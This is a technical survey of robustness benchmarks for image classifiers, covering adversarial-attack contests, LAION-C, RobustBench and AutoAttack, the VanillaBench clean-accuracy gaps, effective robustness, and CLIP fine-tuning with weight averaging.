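The winning attack used limited pixel changes rather than semantic ones. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), the winning team's paper, explains that contestants had no access to the target networks, so the team tested its attacks on substitutes. It raised the limit on pixel changes step by step, from 4 to at most 64 out of 255, and stopped at the smallest change that fooled the substitutes. The runners-up mostly changed fine detail, which people barely notice. The scoring encouraged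 subtle changes because the judges compared each picture with the original and gave the highest marks to those that looked almost the same. A semantic change such as repainting a pickup truck might have lost points for quality, even though the picture would still have shown a pickup truck.

### Shift Happens

According to ICML's description, the workshop collected new tests because scores on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet are strongly correlated with clean ImageNet accuracy and so may add little information. ICML's *Shift Happens* repository lists twelve full contributions, including tests of shifted images, adversarial patches and corruptions that account for a scene's depth.

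Some tests change an image's style but keep its label. *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing* (Salvador and Oberman, 2022) turned ImageNet images into cartoons and coloured-pencil drawings. *ImageNet-D* (Rusak, 2022) contains six kinds of picture, from photographs to quick sketches. Even on the photographs, the best network's error rate was 29.2%, compared with 11.6% on clean ImageNet. Style changes have remained a common test. Dunkel (2025) found that larger models lose less accuracy on average under painting, cartoon and snow effects.

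The organisers promised to score current and future models on the whole collection and publish the results as scorecards. In a copy of the repository from August 2025, three years after the workshop, they were still merging the contributions. Without common scorecards, a developer can choose whichever of the twelve tests a new network does well on.

### LAION-C

ImageNet-C was a held-out test for networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Newer networks train on billions of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only mean that the corruptions are familiar. Li and colleagues designed LAION-C, which uses six stranger distortions. These rebuild each picture as a mosaic of other pictures or from short vertical lines, cover it with shapes or stickers, shift its parts and colours, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard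 pattern. LAION-C is further than ImageNet-C from the web collection LAION (about 70 compared with 40 on a standard measure of the difference between image collections).

LAION-C uses 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and fruit, to make a comparison with people practical. The best network, a large transformer from the EVA family, scored 67.5% on LAION-C and 89.8% on clean ImageNet. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9% and 81.2%. The clean scores are for 1,000 classes, so the difference between a network's two scores is not the accuracy lost to the distortions. Clean accuracy is also an imperfect guide to performance on LAION-C. Two mid-sized transformers with clean scores of 85.4% and 85.5% reached 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C.

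The best of 19 human participants scored 55.2%, lower than the best network's score. But at the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks then rely on the background. Many of these pictures would be invalid in the bird-or-bicycle contest, where nothing may cover the object.

Li and colleagues also broke their own rule once, to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified. They fine-tuned a large transformer on 336,000 training images with the same six distortions. Its average score on LAION-C rose from 57.2% to 87.7%, while its clean accuracy on the 16 classes fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The small loss is encouraging, but the error rate still quadrupled, from 0.2% to 0.8%. The network was also almost perfect on these 16 classes to begin with, so the test could easily miss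 a larger loss on all 1,000 classes.

### Training bans, secret sets and live attackers

The LAION-C experiment shows that a developer could gain 30 points by ignoring a training ban, enough to move a network from ten points behind the leader to twenty points ahead. Barbu and colleagues made a similar one-time exception to ObjectNet's training ban. Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-152 on 64 images per class raised its accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 50%.

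Bans like these, and the one on ImageNet-UA's eight attacks, depend on developers' honesty, and even honest developers can break them by accident when they collect images from the web. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet photograph so that anyone can search a training set for copies, provided the set is open to inspection. ObjectNet's ban covers only the tuning of a network's parameters, so it does not stop developers from choosing the best-scoring network from many. The 2022 OOD-CV challenge went further and allowed only the training images that its organisers supplied. This makes clear which images a network was trained on, but it excludes any network trained on other data.

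A major advantage of public tests is that outsiders can check them. Volkov and colleagues could find the wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set only because the images and labels are public. A secret test set might contain as many mistakes without anyone outside the organising team knowing.

Secrecy gives better protection against training on the test, and all networks are tested on the same pictures, so their scores are comparable from year to year. But developers learn a little about the set from each score. Suppose a team submits twenty equally good networks, each with a true accuracy of 50%, to a secret test of 5,000 images. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high. Limiting submissions reduces this effect. Secrecy also hides the pictures better than it hides the kind of change being tested, because once developers know that a test contains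 rotated objects, they can train on their own pictures of rotated objects.

Live attackers can respond to whatever a defence does, even if its tricks defeat every fixed attack. They can also keep attacking over time. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, the organisers scored attacks against the five best current networks and chose a new five every two weeks. However, the results of such contests depend on who takes part and what the rules reward. A defence might survive 90 days because it is robust or because few skilled people tried to break it, and the CVPR winners had good reason to avoid large semantic changes. People also have to judge every new picture, which makes these contests expensive to keep running.

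Organisers can save successful attacks and reuse them as a lasting test. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a new defence would have had to withstand every picture submitted before it. But the pictures would have been public, and attackers would have made them to fool earlier networks, so a new network might classify them much more easily.

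## VanillaBench and the size of the clean-accuracy cost

The bird-or-bicycle contest required 80% clean accuracy, but such a score is hard to interpret without knowing what an ordinary network would have scored in its place. For pixel-bounded robustness, VanillaBench makes that comparison for 186 published networks, 30 of them on ImageNet.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

VanillaBench takes its robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*RobustBench*, 2020) say they set it up because researchers often overestimated their own defences by testing them with weak attacks. The RobustBench team itself tests each network, using the same attack and the same limit on changes to each pixel value, which is 4/255 on ImageNet.

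The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes. One raises the ordinary loss. The other reduces the correct class's lead relative to other differences among the network's raw scores, so multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't weaken the attack. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square, uses only the network's outputs, so it still works when the gradients are misleading. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that some of these attacks fail badly on certain networks, but at least one of the others works in those cases.

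The RobustBench code comes with a small example in which a CIFAR-10 network labelled 46 of 50 clean images correctly. The first attack fooled it on 19 of those and the second on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 correct, or 52%. Its accuracy under plain projected gradient descent had been 58%.

RobustBench excludes networks that have no useful gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for every image. These designs often stop an attack without making the network robust, as the mock defence of Brown and colleagues did. Because a better attack may appear later, the leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network.

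MeanSparse, a method from 2024, shows why that column matters. It adds a step that removes small variations in a trained network's internal values. On CIFAR-10, the step appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to a note on the RobustBench leaderboard, an attack that used an approximate gradient for the added step lowered the figure to 73.10%, below the network's score without MeanSparse.

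### The gap and its reference points

Bunzel complains that papers on robust training print a new network's clean accuracy but seldom that of the vanilla model it would replace. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether robust training lost two points or ten. VanillaBench therefore reports the gap

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}=a-r,$$

where $a$ is the robust network's clean accuracy and $r$ is a reference accuracy. A negative gap is a loss.

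Most of the references come from the ImageNet leaderboard on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. The leaderboard had 105 entries for ordinary networks. The same-architecture reference is the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust network. The table gives results for the 30 ImageNet networks, with accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points. For the same-year and same-architecture rows, the reference accuracy is the median over the robust networks.

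| Reference | Reference accuracy | Mean gap | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network | 91.00 | −17.88 | −9.52 | −38.08 |
| Best up to the same year | 91.00 | −17.76 | −9.52 | −37.28 |
| Median of the ten best | 89.85 | −16.73 | −8.37 | −36.93 |
| Median ordinary network | 82.60 | −9.48 | −1.12 | −29.68 |
| Same architecture | 83.12 | −8.52 | +0.39 | −20.51 |

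Only the last row comes close to isolating the effect of robust training. The mean gap to the best ordinary network is more than twice as large, because that network also has a better architecture and far more training data than most of the robust ones. The gap to the median happens to be similar to the same-architecture gap, but it depends on which results people submitted to the leaderboard.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the attack may change each pixel value by twice as much, the mean same-architecture gaps are 7.6 and 17.5 points. These gaps are less reliable because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for more than half of the matches on these datasets.

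### The trend by year

The average gap on ImageNet has more than halved since 2020. No robust ImageNet network in the collection dates from 2021.

| Year | Robust networks, mean clean accuracy (%) | Best ordinary network (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 62.56 | 87.54 | −24.98 |
| 2020 | 60.25 | 90.20 | −29.95 |
| 2022 | 72.64 | 91.00 | −18.36 |
| 2023 | 75.88 | 91.00 | −15.12 |
| 2024 | 77.35 | 91.00 | −13.65 |

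Much of the improvement comes from better architectures. The robust networks of 2019 and 2020 were all ResNets or wider ResNets, while most later ones are transformers or ConvNeXts, which also score higher with ordinary training. The drop in clean accuracy within one architecture seems to have shrunk too, though by less. The best robust ResNet-50 of 2020 was 12 points below an ordinary one, while a robust ConvNeXt-B of 2023 was about 8 points below an ordinary one.

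Bunzel names a MeanSparse version of the transformer Swin-L as the most robust ImageNet network, with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 12.2 points below the best ordinary network's and 3.8 below the median. The robust figure is out of date. In the current model list of Croce and colleagues it is 58.92%, evidently after a stronger attack like the one on CIFAR-10, and the network ranks third. The new leader, another Swin-L, has 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy, so the most robust network's gap in clean accuracy hardly changes.

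### One ResNet-50 against six baselines

One of the robust ResNet-50s from 2020 has 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 12 to 27 points lower than that of an ordinary model, depending on which one is used as the baseline, but higher than that of an earlier robust network.

| Baseline | Clean accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network | 91.00 | −26.98 |
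| Best ordinary network up to 2020 | 90.20 | −26.18 |
| Median ordinary network | 82.60 | −18.58 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, newer training | 80.86 | −16.84 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, original training | 76.13 | −12.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 from 2019 | 62.56 | +1.46 |

Papers on robust training usually make the comparison in the last row. It shows progress, since robust accuracy also rose, from 29.22% to 34.96%, but it doesn't measure how much clean accuracy a model loses when trained for robustness.

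The two rows for an ordinary ResNet-50 differ by 4.7 points although the architecture is the same. PyTorch, the software library that distributes both versions, lists the original weights at 76.130% and the newer ones, from an improved training recipe, at 80.858%. The original weights are the better baseline for measuring the effect of adversarial training in 2020, because the robust network was also trained without the newer recipe. Someone choosing a ResNet-50 today would compare the robust network with the newer weights and see a loss of nearly 17 points.

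VanillaBench uses the original weights throughout. Switching to the newer weights for the three robust ResNet-50s would widen the mean ImageNet gap by about half a point.

### Errors in the comparison

The one network that has higher clean accuracy than its reference, by 0.39 points, is probably the ordinary ResNet-50 that RobustBench includes in its ImageNet list for comparison. That ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is exactly 0.39 points above the 76.13% that Bunzel uses as the ResNet-50 reference. VanillaBench's mean clean accuracy of 73.12% also matches the list only if this network is among the 30. Without it, the mean is 73.01%.

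An ordinary ResNet-50 can score higher on RobustBench than its own reference score because the two scores come from different sets of images. The RobustBench instructions specify 5,000 validation images for testing ImageNet networks, and every score in the list is a multiple of 0.02 points, which is consistent with a sample of that size. The reference score covers all 50,000 images. At 76% accuracy, the standard error on 5,000 images is 0.6 points, so a difference of 0.39 points is well within chance.

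Leaving out the ordinary network widens the mean same-architecture gap from 8.5 to 8.8 points, and no robust ImageNet network then has higher clean accuracy than its reference. The only other network in VanillaBench that beats its reference does so by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10, but it is a large network trained with extra data and its reference has a smaller architecture. Correcting the mistake therefore strengthens Bunzel's conclusion.

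The ImageNet matches are also less exact than they look. Bunzel counts all 30 as direct, but ten of the models have a modified first stage, an added MeanSparse step or another design change, or combine two networks.

The leaderboard references have larger problems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has trimmed the lists on Papers with Code, and one of the remaining ImageNet entries scores 38.1% because it learned from only a few examples per class. The 91.0% record is listed even among results "without extra data", although it belongs to CoCa, a model trained on images and text. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports 87.8% for a large transformer trained only on ImageNet images. Measured against that figure, the robust networks' mean loss would be about 15 points instead of 18.

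RobustBench's list is also incomplete. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) includes ViT-g/14, a transformer with a billion weights that isn't among the 30 listed networks. It has 83.9% clean accuracy, higher than the median ordinary network, and 71.0% accuracy under pixel-bounded attack, higher than any listed network. Bunzel's finding that no robust ImageNet network reaches the median therefore holds only for the networks on RobustBench.

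Several figure captions in VanillaBench do not match its tables. The ordinary ImageNet reference is 93.58% in one caption but no higher than 91.00% in the tables. According to another caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are the better source because their yearly ImageNet averages agree with the scores in RobustBench's list.

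VanillaBench also reports robust accuracy at only one perturbation limit. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a ResNet-152 trained against perturbations of up to 16/255 scored 41.0% at the usual limit of 4/255, compared with 46.7% for another adversarially trained ResNet-152. A network trained for larger perturbations can look worse at a small limit, so the study recommends plotting robust accuracy over a range of limits.

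Pixel-bounded robustness is little guide to robustness against semantic changes. Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary network scored 74.4% on CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest simulated fog, while three networks trained against pixel changes scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. The VanillaBench gaps are the clean accuracy lost to pixel-bounded training, and the loss from other kinds of robust training could be much less or more.

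### An equivalent table for semantic robustness

An average-case version is already possible, because RobustBench also ranks networks by accuracy on ImageNet-C and includes an ordinary ResNet-50. That network scores 76.72% on clean images and 39.48% on corrupted ones. The table shows how much other ResNet-50s in Croce and colleagues' list differ from this baseline, in percentage points. NoisyMix combines augmentation with added noise.

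| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyMix | +0.18 | +13.80 |
| AugMix | +0.62 | +9.85 |
| Ordinary and stylised pictures | −1.74 | +6.28 |
| Both, then ordinary pictures | +0.84 | +2.52 |
| Stylised pictures only | −16.64 | +0.44 |

Three of the five networks gained clean accuracy, although NoisyMix classified only nine more of the 5,000 images correctly. No VanillaBench result resembles this. But some of these networks had more training than the ordinary network, and nobody searched for the corruptions that would fool each one.

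A worst-case table would have to list the vanilla model's accuracy under every attack as well as on clean images, which is more than VanillaBench provides. A vanilla model has almost no accuracy under the standard pixel attack, so a table can omit its robust accuracy there. Under semantic attacks, however, it often keeps most of its accuracy, and in Hsiung and colleagues' tests it beat the robust model on rotated images.

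Researchers would also have to agree on the permitted range of each semantic change and have people check samples to confirm that the labels still apply. There is no semantic counterpart to AutoAttack, and one search method would not suit every change, since gradient search misses many harmful rotations that a grid search finds. Researchers would need to compare each robust network with a vanilla network that has the same architecture, data, augmentation and amount of training. They would need to train both several times and test them on all 50,000 validation images. A separate adjustment, effective robustness, would then show whether a network's robust accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy predicts.

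### Recent attempts to narrow the gap

Among the listed ImageNet networks, MixedNUTS (2024) has the smallest loss of clean accuracy against the median. (In the text, Bunzel attributes this result to a ConvNeXt-B, but that network's clean accuracy is 75.90%, and the reported gap fits only MixedNUTS.) MixedNUTS combines the predictions of an ordinary network and a robust one, without further training, and reaches 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy. A robust Swin-L alone reaches 78.92% clean and 59.56% robust accuracy. Compared with the Swin-L, MixedNUTS gains 2.6 points on clean images and loses 1.1 under attack, but it has to run two large networks on every image.

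Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, examined the images on which attacks still succeed after adversarial training. The network's raw scores shifted less on these images than on images where the attack failed, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Wang and Liu conclude that the boundary between classes lies too close to these images, and that training the network to ignore the attack altogether makes this worse. Their method, RPAT, instead trains the network so that half of an attack produces about half of the change in its response.

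In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to a decision boundary that an attack at a tenth of the usual strength could change the predicted label. Weakening the training attack on these images had almost no effect on robust accuracy but could improve clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks on images near the boundary. It also attacks two altered copies of each image, blends the results and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches a corresponding mixture of its predictions for the copies.

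Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the internal activations of a diffusion model as a guide. They add a little noise to the clean photograph and run it through the diffusion model, whose weights stay fixed. The classifier processes the attacked photograph, and an extra term in the loss rewards it for having similar activations:

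$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}-1.2\,\cos\big(g(h(x')),\,h_{\text{diff}}(x_t)\big).$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, $h(x')$ is the classifier's activations on the attacked photograph, and $h_{\text{diff}}(x_t)$ is the diffusion model's activations on the noisy photograph. A small network $g$ translates between the two sets of activations, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The diffusion model isn't needed after training.

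The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, before and after each change. ReBAT is an earlier robust training method.

| Change | Images and network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT to RPAT | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 56.13 → 56.43 | 27.60 → 27.63 |
| RAAT added to ReBAT | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 56.13 → 56.92 | 27.60 → 28.08 |
| Standard adversarial training to RAAT | Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79 → 49.32 | 20.00 → 21.30 |
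| Diffusion guide added | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 |
| Diffusion guide added | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 74.40 → 76.30 | 54.34 → 56.42 |
| Diffusion guide added | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 74.67 → 76.86 | 54.88 → 55.53 |

Both accuracies rose in every row, but neither the table nor the papers' main comparisons include a vanilla model. VanillaBench's reference accuracy for a vanilla PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 is 72.92%. Adding RAAT to ReBAT narrowed the clean-accuracy gap to that reference from 16.8 points to 16.0.

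The diffusion guide helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it closed nearly half of a ten-point gap in clean accuracy with RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet, a slightly smaller network that scores 94.78%. On ImageNet, it brought ConvNeXt-B from about 9.7 to 7.8 points below an ordinary ConvNeXt-Base. The true gap may be larger, because Huang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on other images and added four million generated pictures, while the ordinary network had neither advantage. Their final result is also only slightly better than a robust ConvNeXt-B from 2023, which had 76.02% clean and 55.82% robust accuracy.

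A control experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that the diffusion model itself contributes to robustness. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with a network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% they list for training without a guide.

### Scores that combine clean and robust accuracy

Wang and colleagues rank methods by a single number, either the arithmetic mean of clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$ or their harmonic mean, which they call the natural-robustness ratio:

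$$\text{mean}=\frac{c+r}{2},\qquad \text{NRR}=\frac{2cr}{c+r}.$$

The arithmetic mean is the accuracy a network would have if half of its images were attacked. The harmonic mean has no such interpretation, but it penalises a network for being weak on either measure. Bunzel avoids combining the two accuracies, because any single score hides how much each contributed.

In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Wang and colleagues, HAT has 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy, and ADR has 56.54% and 26.42%. Their arithmetic means are nearly equal, at 41.47 and 41.48, but which method is right more often depends on how many images are attacked. If one image in ten were attacked, HAT would be right 55.6% of the time and ADR 53.5%. If nine in ten were attacked, HAT would be right 27.3% of the time and ADR 29.4%. The harmonic mean favors ADR, at 36.0 to HAT's 33.9.

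The arithmetic mean can favour a network with no robustness. An ordinary PreActResNet-18 with 72.92% clean accuracy and 0% under attack would score 36.5, higher than two published robust methods in the same paper's comparison for this architecture, GAIRAT (35.9) and MAIL (31.6). The ordinary network's harmonic mean would be zero.

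## Effective robustness, a measure that adjusts for clean accuracy

A classifier that is more accurate on clean images is usually more accurate on altered images too. If a new training method raises accuracy on foggy photographs, it may have only made the network a better classifier in general, without teaching it anything about fog. Averaging clean and robust accuracy doesn't separate these two effects. Effective robustness is meant to separate them by comparing a network's accuracy on a changed test set with the accuracy predicted from its clean score.

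Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In their example, model A has 80% accuracy on the clean test and 75% on the changed test, while model B has 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between them, compared with only five for A.

### The formula

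Effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a curve fitted to vanilla models. It is a straight line once both accuracies are on the logit scale:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=w\,\text{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% equals one from 90% to 93.1%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5. A line fitted to plain percentages can predict impossible accuracies at the extremes. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, their new test set, predicts a negative accuracy for any network below 18% clean accuracy.

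Suppose the change halves the odds for every vanilla model ($w=1$ and $b=-\ln 2$). A vanilla model with A's 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. A scores 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. A vanilla model with B's 90% clean accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. B scores 76%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points.

Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is the difference in accuracy on the changed test between a network with the robustness method and the same network without it. They argue that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

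### Results for 204 ImageNet networks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions and fitted the curves to 78 standard networks. Some conditions were synthetic, including 38 kinds of corruption, stylised images and pixel-bounded attacks. Others were natural, meaning the images were unedited, and included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and video frames.

The table shows clean accuracy in percent and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in percentage points for some of their ResNet-50s.

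| Training | Clean accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13 | −0.77 |
| Ordinary, second network | 76.14 | −0.36 |
| CutMix | 78.60 | −1.10 |
| AugMix | 77.54 | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.66 | +0.73 |
| Ordinary and stylised pictures | 74.59 | +0.55 |
| Stylised pictures only | 60.18 | +1.40 |
| Pixel-bounded, limit 4/255 | 62.42 | +0.53 |
| Pixel-bounded, limit 8/255 | 47.91 | +1.35 |
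| Blurred pictures | 31.90 | +1.30 |
| About a billion extra web pictures | 81.18 | +1.35 |

Most of these values are too small to mean much. With 10,000 images in ImageNetV2, the standard error of a score near 64% is about half a point, and the two ordinary networks differ by 0.4 points despite having the same clean accuracy. Among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, the clearest gains came from training on much more data, and the largest of these was 2.1 points. Extra data didn't always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the curve.

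Robustness to synthetic changes carried over poorly to natural ones. Across the non-vanilla networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to pixel attacks. For example, training on saturation changes cut the accuracy lost under those changes from 12 points to 1, but cut the accuracy lost between neighbouring video frames only from 19 points to 18.

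There were exceptions. On ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 10.2 points above the curve. A network trained against pixel attacks, with added layers that remove noise from its internal features, was 22.7 points above the curve and beat its own baseline by 5.7 points. Its clean accuracy was at most 68.3%. Robustness to corruptions was also moderately correlated (0.61) with effective robustness on one set of video frames.

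### When clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

The measure depends on vanilla models lying close to one line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers. On the probit scale, which is very similar to the logit, the line explained 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 99.0% on CIFAR-10 pictures with simulated fog. It also explained 97.5% for models that estimate the pose of rendered objects when the lighting and textures changed. Training for longer, using more of the same data or changing the size of the network moved models along the line but not off it.

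Some changes did not produce such a line. On tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95%. With random noise on CIFAR-10, the line explained only 44% of the variation, but this rose to 93% when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images.

A simple model explains why a line can appear. Let the two classes be bell-shaped clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has an accuracy of $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations to probabilities. Suppose the change moves the centre $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\kappa\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1, and the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

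$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})+\frac{\kappa}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a straight line. The last fraction measures how closely $\Delta$ lines up with the classifier's weights. If $\Delta$ is a random direction, the fraction's size is typically $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.003 in 100,000 dimensions, so every classifier stays near the line. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a $\Delta$ that lines up with the weights of some but not others, so two classifiers with equal clean accuracy may score very differently.

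Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that shifted accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises. On ImageNet-A, the relation is not a straight line because the test consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks with lower clean accuracy than that ResNet-50 score close to chance, while above that level each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Researchers therefore need to check how well the line fits each new test before they report effective robustness on it.

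### CLIP

Some earlier networks had scored far above the curve on a single test such as ImageNet-R. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, was the first to achieve substantial effective robustness consistently across several natural test sets. CLIP can classify without any ImageNet training, which researchers call zero-shot use. It compares a picture with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", one for each class, and picks the best match. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, zero-shot CLIP models narrowed the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy on seven natural test sets by up to 75%.

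Adapting CLIP to ImageNet removed most of this advantage. Fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features on the ImageNet training images raised clean accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. Average accuracy on the seven other sets fell slightly, and accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. The adversarial training experiments showed the same tradeoff in the other direction, with networks losing clean accuracy as they became more robust.

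### Averaging weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a way to avoid most of this exchange. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet in the usual way and then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.4 becomes 0.3. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run. The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP's largest model.

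| Network | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and accuracy under distribution shift by 8.3 points. The comparison is fair because the two networks share the same architecture, data and fine-tuning run.

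Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights normally produces a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues also studied a simpler version that fine-tunes only the last layer, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two networks' scores. The fine-tuned network was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot network was more confident on the shifted sets, so the average tended to follow whichever network was better suited to the image.

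Their experiments also show that clean accuracy is a poor guide to the robustness of fine-tuned CLIP models. Two learning rates produced models whose clean accuracies differed by 0.3 points but whose shifted accuracies differed by up to eight. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) added a penalty during fine-tuning that favours simpler functions. At every mixture of pre-trained and fine-tuned weights, fine-tuning with the penalty gave a better combination of clean and shifted accuracy than fine-tuning without it.

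### The choice of reference set

Effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy to measure how good a classifier is, which is questionable for a model that never trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

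A model tends to score lower on a reference set that doesn't match its training data. The lower score reduces the accuracy predicted for the shifted test, so the model appears to exceed the prediction. ImageNet's wrong labels may add to the effect, because a zero-shot model hasn't been trained on them.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two clean scores, $x$ on ImageNet and $y$ on a test set from the other training collection:

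$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b.$$

For CLIP models trained on the web collection LAION, average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to 0.0. On ImageNet-R, the fit explained 98% of the variation, up from 22%. WiSE-FT models that started from LAION training kept more of their advantage, which fell from 8.3 points to 4.7. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT because it is unclear which training distribution an averaged network belongs to.

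The revised measure needs a test set from each model's training data, so nobody outside OpenAI could apply it properly to the original CLIP, whose training images are private. ImageNet is still a common reference even for CLIP, as in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026).

### Training pictures that resemble the test

CLIP's training data may also have included the kinds of images that the tests treat as unfamiliar. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to the choice of training images and finds that their number, the captions and the loss function contribute little or nothing. This leaves open whether CLIP learned something general from those images or whether they simply included the test conditions.

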